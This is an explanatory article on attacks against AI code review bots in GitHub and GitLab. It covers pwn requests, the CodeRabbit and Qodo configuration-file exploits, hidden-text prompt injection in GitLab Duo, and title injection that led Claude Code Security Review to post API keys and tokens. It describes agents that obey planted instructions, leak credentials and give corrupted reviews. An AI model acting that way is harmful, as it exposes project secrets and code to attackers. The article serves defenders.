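# Attacks on AI Code Review Bots Through Pull Requests and CI Permissions

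## How a review bot runs on a pull request and what it can reach

An AI code review bot is a program that uses a language model to read a proposed change to a software project and comment on it or, in some set-ups, approve it. Maintainers, the people who run a project, use these bots to catch bugs and security holes before a change goes in, and to reduce their own reading. On an open-source project, anyone with an account can propose a change. The bot holds credentials that belong to the project or to the company behind the bot. These are usually a key for paid access to the language model and a token for posting on the project's pages. During 2025 and 2026, researchers and attackers found several ways for a stranger to attack these bots through a proposed change.

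Most of the known cases come from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, so the terms below are GitHub's.

### Repositories, pull requests and workflows

A project on GitHub lives in a repository, a folder of files and the history of every change to them. Only people with write access can change it directly. An outsider makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, edits the copy, and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project can review and merge into the original. (GitLab, a rival site, calls it a merge request.) The outsider writes the title, the description and every changed line. On a public repository, all of this is posted before any maintainer has looked at it, and anyone can read the pull request and its comments.

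Maintainers use continuous integration (CI) to run checks automatically whenever code or project content changes, for example to confirm that the code compiles and passes the tests. GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions, which maintainers control with workflows, text files in the repository that list what to run and when. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a workflow and how it runs. An event in the repository, such as a new pull request, triggers the workflow. The workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job runs on a runner, a machine that GitHub or the project provides. A job is a series of steps, and each step either runs a command or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from another repository. Many workflows begin with GitHub's own checkout action, which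 copies the repository's files onto the runner.

Jobs often need credentials, which come from two places. A maintainer can store secrets with the project, such as a package registry password or a model provider's API key, and workflows can use them by name. GitHub also creates a new credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job. According to GitHub, this token works only on the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Until then, its holder can do whatever the workflow's permissions allow, which may range from only reading files to pushing new code. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says that in a project created before February 2023, a workflow that sets no permissions gets write access to everything unless someone has changed the default.

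### Renting a bot or running one

A maintainer who wants a review bot can rent one as a hosted service or run one inside the project's own workflow.

Renting means installing a GitHub App, an outside service with a fixed set of permissions on the repositories the maintainer selects. When a pull request arrives, GitHub notifies the vendor. The vendor's server fetches the code, runs any bundled analysers (conventional programs that check code for errors), sends the material to a language model and posts the result as a comment. The vendor supplies both the machine and the model key. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, from the security company Wiz, treats an installed app as part of the project's trusted zone, because installation itself grants the permissions. The vendor identifies itself to GitHub with the app's private key, and that one key lets it obtain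 tokens for every repository where the app is installed. An attacker who breaks into the vendor through one customer's pull request can therefore reach other customers too. This is why the flaw at the review service CodeRabbit, where an analyser's configuration file led to code execution, mattered far beyond one project.

Alternatively, a project can call the bot as an action in its own workflow, using Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action or Google's Gemini CLI Action, for example. The bot then runs on the project's runner, typically a virtual machine that GitHub supplies for one job and then discards. The project pays for the model and stores the API key as a secret, and the bot usually posts its comments with the job's GITHUB_TOKEN. Like the token a hosted service uses, GITHUB_TOKEN is an installation token for a GitHub App, but it covers one repository for the length of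 a job, while the vendor of a hosted service can keep issuing itself new tokens for all its customers.

A break-in on a project's runner thus exposes less. But the maintainers now make all the security decisions themselves. They decide which events start the bot, what its token may do, and which other secrets the job receives. They must also decide how much the model may do, because these actions run agents, which are language models that can use tools such as reading files or running commands. Wang and colleagues note that an agent may inherit the files, token permissions and outside credentials of the workflow around it. The defaults differ considerably between products. In Wiz's comparison, Claude Code Action and Gemini CLI Action could both write files and push commits. Codex Action could write only in the working folder and ran its shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment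 that limits what a program can read, change or contact. GitHub's own AI Inference action had no file-writing or shell tools.

Actions are easier to count than hosted services because each leaves a line in a workflow file that anyone can search for. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 GitHub code search that returned about 30,300 workflow files referencing Claude Code Action, 2,200 referencing Codex Action and 1,600 referencing Gemini CLI Action. Wiz, whose tests used models from 2025 and earlier, had reported Claude Code Action in over 12,000 public workflows, so its use has probably more than doubled since. Some of the files may belong to abandoned projects or call the agent for jobs other than review, and the counts exclude private repositories and hosted bots. They show that the set-up is now common, but they don't measure how many projects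 are open to attack.

### One pull request under two triggers

Whether a stranger's pull request can do harm depends heavily on one line of the workflow, the one that names the trigger. Suppose a public project has this small review workflow, in which the review bot's name is fictitious:

```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
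    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: example/review-bot@v1
        with:
          api_key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_API_KEY }}
```

The permissions block requests a token that can read the code and post on pull requests. The job copies the files to the runner, then starts the bot with the project's model key. An outsider opens a pull request from a fork.

Under the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the merge commit, a trial merge of the outsider's changes into the project. The outsider can therefore change the workflow that runs. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how GitHub limits the risk. For pull requests from forks, GitHub makes the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only, whatever the workflow file requests, and withholds the project's other secrets. GitHub may also hold the run until a maintainer approves it.

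The checkout step then puts the merge commit on the runner, including everything the outsider changed. When the bot starts, its API key is empty, so it cannot call the model. Even if it could, its token would not let it post the answer. The outsider controls nearly everything on the runner, but there is little there worth stealing. This setup keeps the project safe, but it also prevents the bot from reviewing the pull request.

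These limits apply to pull requests from forks. RunsOn, a vendor of runners for GitHub Actions, notes that a pull request from a branch of the same repository normally gets the usual secrets and token, since its author already has write access. The administrator of a private repository can also send secrets and tokens with write access to workflows from forks.

A maintainer who wants the bot to review strangers' work can get around the missing key by changing the first line of the workflow to `on: pull_request_target`. GitHub then takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, which the outsider doesn't control. Because the instructions are the project's own, GitHub supplies the secrets and allows the token to write. The checkout step, if left unchanged, also copies the default branch, so the runner has the credentials but doesn't yet have any of the outsider's code.

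It also contains nothing to review, because the proposed change is still in the fork. The bot has to fetch the change, and how it does so determines what the outsider gains.

One way to give the model a pull request is to request its title, description and changed lines from GitHub and pass them on as text. The outsider then controls some of the model's input, but the files on disk are still the project's. The other way is to check out the pull request so that the agent can explore the changed files in place. This puts the outsider's files on a machine with the project's credentials, and any later step that executes one of them completes the attack. Security researchers call this attack a "pwn request". GitHub's guide gives the example of a test command that runs a build file from the fork, and installing dependencies can have the same effect.

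The mistake is older than AI reviewers. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, written for the Python Software Foundation, Fiedler and Larson (2026) list projects harmed by it, including Ultralytics, a Python package that attackers used to publish malicious releases in December 2024. The safe and unsafe workflows can differ by a single line, so they don't blame careless maintainers. GitHub has since tightened both the checkout action and the trigger. The checkout action now blocks the common unsafe patterns by default, as GitHub (2026) announced in June, and GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) schedules a block on the trigger in public repositories that have not expressly allowed it.

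Many bots also start when someone mentions them in a comment. Fiedler and Larson warn that the trigger for this, `issue_comment`, gives a workflow the repository's token and secrets no matter who wrote the comment. Wiz found that, by default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action run only for users or apps with write access, while Gemini CLI Action and several others leave that check to whoever writes the workflow.

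GitHub advises projects that must fetch a fork's code under `pull_request_target` to inspect it only as data and never execute it. This rule is clear for a conventional program that only compares or counts lines, but much less clear for an agent, because the text an agent reads can change what it does next.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), prompt injection works because the operator's instructions and the material to be processed end up in one sequence of tokens (the units of text a model works on), and the model cannot reliably rank instructions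 by where they came from. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something its maker forbids. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who wrote something the model read, and the victim is the user or operator.

An attacker can try to manipulate a review bot through the pull request it reads. For example, the description might claim that project policy requires reviewers to include diagnostic details in their report. A human reviewer would find this odd, but a model may comply, depending on the model, the wording and where the sentence appears in its input. Wiz advises projects to assume that an attacker who controls the input will succeed, and to concentrate on who can supply input and how much damage a successful attack could do. This assumption is too pessimistic for any single attempt, but it is a sensible basis for design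 because an attacker can reword a failed attempt and open another pull request.

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", a successful prompt injection can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to plant the instruction or no way to get the data out.

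The example workflow under `pull_request_target` has all of them. The untrusted content is the pull request. The private data are the credentials on the runner, and there may be more of these than the maintainer realises. The model key is in the bot's process memory. Isbarov and colleagues found that, by default, the checkout action leaves a copy of the GITHUB_TOKEN on disk for later steps to use. Wiz adds that actions for logging in to cloud services also write credential files, and that models protect these less reliably than secrets with familiar names. Even a small set of tools can be enough to find these credentials. Google's sample review workflow, as Isbarov and colleagues tested it, allowed the agent only a few basic commands for printing and searching text, but the printing commands work on credential files as well as source files.

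A review bot can leak data through its comments, because its job is to publish text where the pull request's author can read it. A firewall that blocks every unknown address does not stop the bot from posting a token in a review comment. On a public repository, the run's log can also leak data, because strangers can read it. A project cannot shut off the untrusted content without refusing to review outsiders' pull requests, and it cannot shut off the comments without losing the review. The credentials are the easiest of the three to restrict. GitHub does this for forks under `pull_request`, but the bot then doesn't work.

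### Code execution, stolen credentials and corrupted reviews

Attacks on review bots lead to one or more of three outcomes, and a defence against one may not prevent the others.

Code execution means that the attacker's commands run on the machine that hosts the bot, whether a vendor's server or a project's runner. This can happen without fooling a model. A pwn request runs the commands through an ordinary build script, and an analyser that loads a configuration file from the pull request may also run them. If the bot is an agent with a shell, prompt injection can cause it to run them too. The attacker can then usually read whatever the bot could read, so code execution tends to lead to stolen credentials.

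Credentials can also leak without any foreign code running, when an agent reads a file it has permission to read and repeats the contents in a comment. The damage depends on which credential leaks. A GITHUB_TOKEN works only until the job ends, and only for what the workflow's permissions allow, though a prepared attacker may need just a few seconds to push a commit. A model provider's API key normally works until somebody notices the leak and revokes it. A hosted service's private key is the worst to lose, because it gives access to so many repositories.

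In a corrupted review, the attacker gets the bot to approve a harmful change or to leave the one dangerous line out of an otherwise competent report. The lethal trifecta does not cover this case, because the attacker doesn't need a secret or a way to send data out, only a model that reads the pull request and someone who relies on its answer. Isbarov and colleagues produced such reviews without shell access or stolen credentials, so taking away the agent's tools would not have prevented them. This outcome is also the hardest to notice, since the only trace is a missing remark. The harm depends on how the project uses the bot's review. If a maintainer still reads every change, a corrupted review removes one of two checks and perhaps makes the maintainer less watchful. A workflow that merges whatever the bot approves would put the attacker's code straight into the project.

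## CodeRabbit: code execution through an analyser's configuration file

In January 2025 Nils Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, opened a pull request that made the production server of CodeRabbit, a hosted review service, run a program Amiet had written. The program sent back the server's credentials, including the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App. Amiet reports in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025) that the service advertised 1 million repositories under review and was the most installed app in the GitHub marketplace's AI assistance category, with over 80,000 installations.

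Amiet signed up for a free trial of CodeRabbit, created a private repository, installed the app on it and opened the pull request there. A pwn request works only on a project whose workflow contains a mistake, but an attacker can become a customer of a hosted service. No other customer had to make a mistake for the attack to work, and none would have seen the pull request.

### RuboCop and its configuration file

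Besides its language models, CodeRabbit runs analysers on the code it reviews. Its documentation listed dozens of these analysers in early 2025. An analyser ran if the customer's settings enabled it, the pull request contained files of the right type, and the change was large enough. Projects could supply a configuration file for each analyser. Amiet searched the list for an analyser that would run code named in such a file, and found RuboCop, which checks Ruby programs for errors and poor style. According to the documentation, CodeRabbit looked for a file called `.rubocop.yml` anywhere in the repository and passed it to RuboCop.

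Such a file mostly contains harmless preferences, such as which style rules to apply. But some teams write their own rules, which are Ruby code. RuboCop's *Plugin Configuration* describes the `require` setting, which lists Ruby files for RuboCop to load when it starts. Ruby executes a file as it loads it, so anyone who controls the configuration file can run a program. RuboCop has since added a setting for plugins, but its maintainers have no plans to remove `require`, because RuboCop's internal extensions use it.

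This is a feature of RuboCop, and on a developer's laptop it is a reasonable one. The developer has usually written the configuration file, or trusts the colleagues who did. On CodeRabbit's server, the file came from whoever had opened the pull request, and the machine held credentials that affected every customer. (Misplaced trust in configuration later caused a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI as well.)

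Amiet's pull request contained a RuboCop configuration file, a short Ruby program for the file to load, and enough filler code to make CodeRabbit run RuboCop. CodeRabbit executed the program during an ordinary review, which copied the server's environment variables to a machine that Amiet controlled.

### The model's part in the attack

Amiet did not need prompt injection, because the language model did not control whether the program ran. CodeRabbit started RuboCop, and RuboCop loaded the file, as its documentation describes. A model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the attack, and a code-checking service without any AI would have had the same flaw if it ran RuboCop the same way.

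Much of Kudelski's research on AI developer tools followed this pattern. Amiet and Nathan Hamiel, Kudelski's senior director of research, presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The talk's full title, given in Hamiel's *Hack To The Future Slides And Content* (2025), refers to "old school vulns" in AI-powered tools. In an interview with The AI Summit about the talk, Hamiel said that "pretty much all" of their cases involved no prompt injection. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) instead suggests that the researchers stole CodeRabbit's keys using malicious prompts in data that the analysers pulled in, but Amiet's write-up describes no such prompts.

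The model reviewed the pull request correctly. While the program was running, CodeRabbit posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. Amiet explains that the bot did not recognise that the code was running on CodeRabbit's own production system. The comment advised a developer on whether to merge the code, but rejecting the pull request would not have stopped code that was already running.

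CodeRabbit could in principle have run its analysers only after the model had judged a pull request safe. But an attacker could then have tried to use prompt injection to change that judgement, so the company would have replaced a conventional flaw with exposure to prompt injection.

### One private key for every customer

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Developers often use them to supply credentials. CodeRabbit's review service kept its production credentials in environment variables, so RuboCop received them too, although it didn't need them to check Ruby code.

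The variables Amiet received included API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, with separate keys for free, trial, paid and open-source use. They also included the address, user name and password of a PostgreSQL database, a GitLab access token, an encryption password, and credentials for several outside services, such as the issue tracker Jira. The most dangerous variable was the GitHub App's private key.

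GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* explains how an app uses this key. The app's owner writes a short statement called a JSON Web Token (JWT), which contains the app's identity, the time of issue and an expiry time, and signs it with the private key. GitHub checks the signature against the matching public key. The owner can then exchange the JWT for an installation access token, which works for one account or organisation that has installed the app. Unless the owner requests narrower access, the token has all of the app's permissions on every repository that the account selected.

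An attacker with the private key could have found a particular target's installation from the user or organisation name alone, without searching through all 80,000.

Amiet writes that an access token lasts ten minutes at most, but GitHub's documentation says it lasts one hour. Amiet probably confused it with the JWT, which does have a ten-minute limit and is what the figure applies to in Amiet's sample code. The difference hardly matters for someone who has the private key, because they can keep creating new tokens until the app's owner deletes the key.

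The app's permissions, which are public, allowed it to write to a repository's contents, issues, pull requests and commit statuses (the pass or fail marks that checks attach to a commit). With these permissions, an attacker could have copied private code, pushed commits or rewritten a project's history. The attacker could also have replaced the files on a project's release page with malware, which people would then have downloaded from the official source.

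CodeRabbit's app lacked the separate Workflows permission that GitHub requires for changes to the `.github/workflows` folder, so an attacker could not have rewritten a workflow to send out the project's secrets. Amiet regards this as a partial barrier, because existing workflows often run build scripts and tests stored elsewhere in the repository, and an attacker with write access can change those. Whether that would expose any secrets depends on the project. In earlier work on the review bot Qodo Merge, Amiet had found a project where it would.

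GitHub calls the private key "the single most valuable secret for a GitHub App" and advises app developers to keep it in a key vault, a store that signs statements on request but never releases the key. GitHub also allows developers to keep the key in an environment variable, as CodeRabbit did, but warns that anyone who gets into the environment can read the key and go on authenticating as the app.

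If the key had been in a vault that the server could access, Amiet's code might still have been able to request signatures for as long as it ran on the server. But once CodeRabbit had stopped the code, the last JWT would have expired within ten minutes and the last access token about an hour after it was issued. By contrast, an attacker with a copy of the key could have kept signing JWTs from anywhere until CodeRabbit replaced the key.

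Customers could do little to protect themselves beyond installing the app on fewer repositories. Configuring everything carefully did not make them less exposed.

### What Amiet did and what was possible

Amiet did far less than the credentials allowed, to avoid disrupting a production service. Going through every installation would have taken thousands of requests in CodeRabbit's name and might have used up the app's GitHub quota.

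| Target | What Amiet reports doing | What an attacker could have done |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit's production server | Ran code, copied the environment variables, listed a few directories and read a couple of files | Disrupted the service and probably copied its source code |
| CodeRabbit's database | Obtained the address and password | Connected to it from the server and destroyed data |
| CodeRabbit's own private repositories | Listed them, using the app's key | Copied or changed them |
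| Customers' GitHub installations | Went through a couple to confirm that the key worked | Looked up any customer by name and listed its repositories |
| Customers' code | Nothing | Read private code, pushed commits and replaced release files |

Amiet does not report testing write access to a customer's repository. It very likely would have worked, since the app had write permission and GitHub includes that permission in the app's tokens by default. Some projects may have restricted who could push to their main branch, but the app could still write to everyone's code in some form.

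The number of repositories is less certain. The title of Amiet's write-up puts write access at 1 million repositories, which is CodeRabbit's own figure for everything under review. Amiet notes that this probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key does not open. The stolen GitLab token may have opened some of them, but the write-up describes no attempt to use it. The figure of 80,000 installations covers only GitHub, but it counts accounts and organisations, each of which may have given CodeRabbit access to one repository or to hundreds. It also dates from August 2025, months after the attack. The key would clearly have opened at least tens of thousands of repositories, and perhaps many hundreds of thousands.

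### CodeRabbit's repair

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025, and CodeRabbit acknowledged it the same day. CodeRabbit's chief executive writes in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that the company confirmed the flaw and switched RuboCop off within one hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three, and had a fix in production within twelve. CodeRabbit told Kudelski on 30 January that the problem was fixed. Kudelski presented the case at Black Hat on 7 August and published the write-up on 19 August, the same day as CodeRabbit's response.

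According to CodeRabbit, its analysers were supposed to run in a sandbox, and RuboCop was the only one running outside it, which the chief executive calls an oversight. The variables that Amiet obtained fit this explanation, because they include the name and home directory of a user account called "jailuser", which CodeRabbit had apparently created to confine its tools. If so, the company already had the right defence, but leaving one of its dozens of tools outside the sandbox was enough to let the attack succeed.

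CodeRabbit moved RuboCop into the sandbox and searched its systems for other services running outside it. It also added automated checks that block the deployment of any service without a sandbox, and updated its security training. The automated checks are probably the most useful change, because they don't depend on engineers remembering to sandbox each new analyser.

Kudelski's account supports CodeRabbit's claims that it replied quickly, switched off RuboCop and replaced credentials. Only CodeRabbit's word supports the timings in hours, the result of the search, the claim that the new checks work and the assurance about customers. In the heading of its response, CodeRabbit claims that nobody accessed customer data, but in the text it claims only that an investigation found no evidence of access. The strength of that finding depends on how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox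 and how complete the company's logs were, and the response covers neither. Amiet also used the key to go through a couple of installations, so the heading is accurate only if a customer's identity does not count as customer data.

In September 2025 the company described a more thorough redesign. According to CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* (2025), each review now gets its own container and sandbox. The sandbox cannot reach CodeRabbit's internal network, and its only credential is a short-lived token for the repository under review. The company has separated token issuing from the processes that handle code, so those processes no longer hold permanent secrets. It also rate-limits and logs token use. This account, too, comes from the company itself.

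The redesign follows most of Amiet's advice. Amiet argues that a service running dozens of outside tools cannot find and block every way of executing code through them, because any update or new tool may add another. It is safer to assume that strangers' code will run, and to give each tool an isolated environment without credentials. Amiet also recommends limiting each environment's connections to approved addresses, or blocking them all if the tool doesn't need the internet. CodeRabbit's tools may still connect to the internet "when required".

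If the September description is accurate, Amiet's attack would now yield a token for Amiet's own repository. An outsider might still do some harm by sending a pull request to someone else's project, if an analyser again ran code from it. The sandbox would then contain a token for the victim's repository, which the code might be able to use or send out. The damage would depend on whether the token allows writing to the repository. GitHub lets an app request tokens with fewer permissions than the app has, and CodeRabbit says that each process can reach only what it needs for the pull request. CodeRabbit does not say whether that rules out pushing commits. Its claim that an attacker in the sandbox would find "nothing of value" is therefore too strong, though the loss would be confined to one project and a short period.

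CodeRabbit has also narrowed what RuboCop will load. As of 2026, CodeRabbit's *RuboCop* lists fifteen permitted entries for the `require` setting, all of them standard packages. If a project's configuration includes any other entry, or if the configuration cannot be checked safely, CodeRabbit skips RuboCop, so some projects with custom rules lose part of their review. The list covers only RuboCop. CodeRabbit still chooses among many third-party analysers based on what it finds in a repository, so the sandbox matters more for analysers other than RuboCop.

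### Qodo Merge before and after CodeRabbit

Amiet's interest in review bots began with PR-Agent, an open-source bot that Kudelski's own developers were using in 2024. Its maker, CodiumAI, renamed itself Qodo that autumn, and the bot became Qodo Merge. Users give the bot commands by commenting on a pull request, for example `/ask` followed by a question. *Careful Where You Code* (Amiet, 2024) described two flaws in how the bot handled these comments.

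One of them was a true prompt injection. The bot inserted the question directly into the model's prompt, so the person asking could steer the answer, which the bot then posted under its own account. GitLab treats certain lines in a comment as commands, called quick actions, and runs them with the rights of whoever posted the comment. On a public project, a non-member could therefore get the bot to approve a merge request, close it or change its target branch, if the bot's account had the right to do so. Amiet could not get the bot to merge anything, because GitLab's merge command needs an additional value that the bot never sent. But on projects that require a certain number of approvals before a merge, an outsider could use the bot to supply one.

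The other flaw let a comment change any of the bot's settings, regardless of how the model behaved. These settings included the addresses of the services the bot connected to. If an attacker replaced GitHub's address with that of a machine they controlled, the bot would log in there and send its token. The same method worked for GitLab tokens and OpenAI keys. An attacker could also hide the setting from people reading the comment.

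For projects that ran the bot in a GitHub workflow, the stolen credential was the GITHUB_TOKEN. Users who followed the bot's official installation instructions gave this token permission to write to the repository's contents. Amiet wrote a server to use each token as soon as it arrived, before the workflow job ended.

Amiet examined how far this could go using the workflows of laos, a blockchain project. Its review workflow set no permissions, and the repository was old enough for GitHub's former default to apply, so the token could write to almost everything. An attacker could not use the token to edit workflow files, but could use it to change a build script and start the workflow that ran the script. That workflow also logged in to Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software. In a simplified copy of this set-up, Amiet's altered script redirected the login and captured the Docker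 Hub password. An attacker with the same access to the repositories of CodeRabbit's customers could have used this method wherever a project's workflows allowed it.

A search in August 2024 found over 150 projects running the bot as a GitHub action. *AI Meets Git* (Amiet, 2024), the slides for a talk at the 38C3 hacker conference in Hamburg that December, named some of the affected projects, including a repository of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the self-driving software Autoware. Neither flaw had been fixed by the time of the talk. Kudelski had first contacted CodiumAI in July. The main developer referred Amiet to the person in charge of security, and further messages went unanswered. Amiet published the findings on 29 August, and in November the flaws received the identifiers CVE-2024-51355 and CVE-2024-51356. After the talk, an audience member suggested looking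 at CodeRabbit next.

Qodo eventually released fixes. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how the fix for the settings flaw failed. The fix was a list of settings that comments could not change, which Amiet had suggested in 2024. But the library that managed the bot's settings could also evaluate expressions in a value, and Amiet used this to change a forbidden setting without naming it. Qodo added to the list, and Amiet found another way around it.

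The hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, used the same library and also read a configuration file from the customer's repository. Amiet put an expression in that file that copied the server's environment variables into a setting with a harmless name. The bot normally identified secrets by the names of their settings, so when asked to display its configuration, it posted the copied secrets in a comment. They included a key with administrator rights to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Amiet reported this in April 2025. Qodo replied by the next day with a fix that disabled expression evaluation, and it released the fix for the open-source version in May.

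That fixed the vulnerability but left the library's other features in place. In September 2025 Amiet found that a configuration file could tell the library to load a Python file from the server's disk, which also executes it. He still had to get a Python file onto the server. Qodo had recently added a feature that answered questions using a project's documentation, and it briefly copied the documentation's repository to the server. Amiet put a Python file among the documents and triggered the loading before the server deleted the copy. On the second try, the file ran on the production server for Qodo's GitHub App, which had over 15,000 installations and permission to write to customers' code.

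The program also returned the AWS key, the same one as in April. Qodo had fixed the flaw but had not replaced the stolen credential, so anyone else who had obtained it could have kept using it for months. CodeRabbit says it replaced its credentials within three hours.

Qodo told Kudelski that the AWS key belonged to a development environment without customer data. Amiet replied with a list of servers and secrets in the account, several with "prod" in their names, and Qodo said they were misnamed. Outsiders cannot verify this, but Amiet points out that the answer makes little difference to customers' risk, because code running on the production server could reach their repositories without the key.

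Qodo then stopped the library from loading other files, disabled some of its other risky features, and replaced the key. According to Amiet, Qodo had fixed all of these flaws by October 2025, including the two from 2024. Projects that still run an old version of the open-source bot don't have the fixes.

CodeRabbit and Qodo eventually replied, but in August 2025 Amiet wrote that other vendors Kudelski had contacted never did and that their products were still vulnerable. He did not name them, so their customers had no way of knowing they were at risk.

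## Claude Code Security Review: instructions in a pull request's title

The attack on CodeRabbit would have worked with any language model, because an analyser ran the attacker's program. Other researchers attacked the model itself by writing instructions into the titles, descriptions, comments and code that a review bot has to read. The bots then leaked private code and credentials. The most detailed case concerns Claude Code Security Review, an action from Anthropic that looks for security holes in pull requests. Two security companies had published similar attacks before this case became public in April 2026.

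### Hidden text in GitLab merge requests

GitLab Duo, GitLab's built-in assistant, runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers questions about code and merge requests. In May 2025, Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* described how outsiders could steer it. Legit's researchers planted instructions in merge request descriptions and comments, commit messages, issues and source code. Duo followed them in all of these places because it draws on the whole page to answer a question. A person reading the page could easily miss the instructions, since some were written in invisible Unicode characters and others in white text.

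The researchers used such hidden text to get Duo to recommend a malicious software package, present a dangerous link as safe, and describe a malicious merge request as harmless. The last of these is a corrupted review, and it required only placing the text in something Duo would read anyway.

Stealing data took more work. Duo acts with the permissions of the person using it, so it can open private projects that the attacker cannot. The researchers got the data out by exploiting how GitLab displayed Duo's answers. The page formatted each answer line by line as it arrived and rendered some HTML too early. A filter removed scripts but allowed image tags. The researchers therefore used hidden text to instruct Duo to fetch the changes in a private merge request, encode them, and add them to the address of an image on the researchers' server. When a victim asked Duo an ordinary question about a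 file in a public project, the victim's browser tried to load the image and so sent the private code to that server. Legit Security adds that the same method could leak confidential issues, including reports of unfixed vulnerabilities.

In a comment under the same title, Willison called this another case of "the classic Markdown image exfiltration attack". It has every part of his lethal trifecta, and the image sends the data out.

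Legit Security reported the attack on 12 February 2025, and GitLab confirmed it had fixed both the HTML flaw and the prompt injection. The patch Legit Security describes stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside domains. That blocks the theft, but it wouldn't by itself stop a hidden sentence from changing what Duo tells a reviewer about a merge request.

### Issue text in a workflow's prompt

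An agent in a GitHub workflow can start as soon as a stranger posts something, whereas an attacker on GitLab had to wait until somebody asked Duo a question. *PromptPwnd*, which Daelman wrote for the security company Aikido in December 2025, described this risk. Maintainers often write the agent's prompt as a template, and GitHub inserts the title and body of each new issue or pull request into it. If the agent also has credentials and a tool for publishing text, it meets all the conditions of the lethal trifecta.

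Google used such a workflow to sort incoming issues in the repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The workflow passed each issue's title and body through environment variables, a standard precaution that keeps a shell from executing a stranger's text as a command. But this does not protect a model, which still reads the text. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to issues and pull requests. Its permitted commands could only print text and view, edit or comment on issues.

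Aikido tested the attack in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Its researchers filed an issue about a broken login button and added a passage that imitated extra instructions from the project's GEMINI.md file. The agent followed the passage and edited the issue to include the credentials. On the real repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

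The attack can work even if the stranger's text isn't pasted into the prompt. Claude Code Action checks for write access by default, but a project can turn this check off. Daelman writes that when it was off, Aikido could almost always make the agent leak a privileged token, even if the agent had fetched the text itself with its tools.

Aikido counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with affected workflows but did not name them. The number is hard to interpret. Daelman says that only some workflows had a confirmed path to exploitation and that some of the attacks required a collaborator's permissions. A stranger may therefore have been able to attack fewer than five of the companies. On the other hand, Aikido suspected that many others had the same flaw. (Aikido sells a scanner that looks for it.)

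### From the title to a review comment

When Aikido published, Anthropic had known since October about a similar attack on its own reviewer, which the security researcher Aonan Guan had reported privately. Guan then tried the method on other vendors' agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) made the results public on 15 April. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the usual term for the servers from which attackers direct machines they have broken into. Guan needed no such server because the instructions and the stolen credentials travelled through GitHub.

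Anthropic had launched the action to review new pull requests automatically. Its Python program prepares the prompt, runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and posts the agent's results. According to Guan, the program inserted the pull request's title into the prompt without sanitising it. A title could therefore seem to end the description of the pull request and begin a new instruction.

The agent could act on that instruction because it was able to run shell commands. Claude Code accepts a list of permitted or forbidden tools when it starts, but the program supplied neither. The agent also inherited all of the program's environment variables, as RuboCop had on CodeRabbit's server. RuboCop did not need CodeRabbit's keys, but Claude Code needs a credential to reach its model, so Anthropic could not simply have left out the API key.

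In Guan's first test, which was harmless, the title told the agent to run `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, and to report the result as a security finding. The agent did so. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), an article in The Register, reports that Anthropic then asked whether the method could also reach credentials. Guan's next demonstration used a command that lists running processes and their environment variables. The output contained the Anthropic API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN.

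The agent returns its findings to the program as structured data, and the program posts them as comments on the pull request. It posted the stolen credentials just as it would have posted a warning about a bug. The credentials also appeared in the run's log, which Guan considers the stealthier way to retrieve them because maintainers seldom look there.

Lyons describes how an attacker could then hide the attack by changing the title to something like "fix typo", closing the pull request and deleting the bot's comment. An outsider cannot normally delete a bot's comment, though the stolen token might allow it while the job is still running.

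How much the attacker gains depends on the workflow. In Anthropic's example workflow, the GITHUB_TOKEN can read the repository's contents and write to pull requests but cannot push code, so the longer-lived API key is more valuable to the attacker. Other secrets are at risk only if the maintainer has made them available to the job.

### Who could have used the title

Guan ran the attack in a demonstration repository, so the test doesn't show who could have used it against a real project. The example workflow in the README for the action, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, uses the `pull_request` trigger. With that trigger, GitHub withholds the API key when a stranger opens a pull request from a fork of a public project, so the model never reads the title. If a public project copied the example unchanged, an attacker would need write access to open the pull request from a branch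 of the same repository. A private project that sends its secrets to forks would also be exposed.

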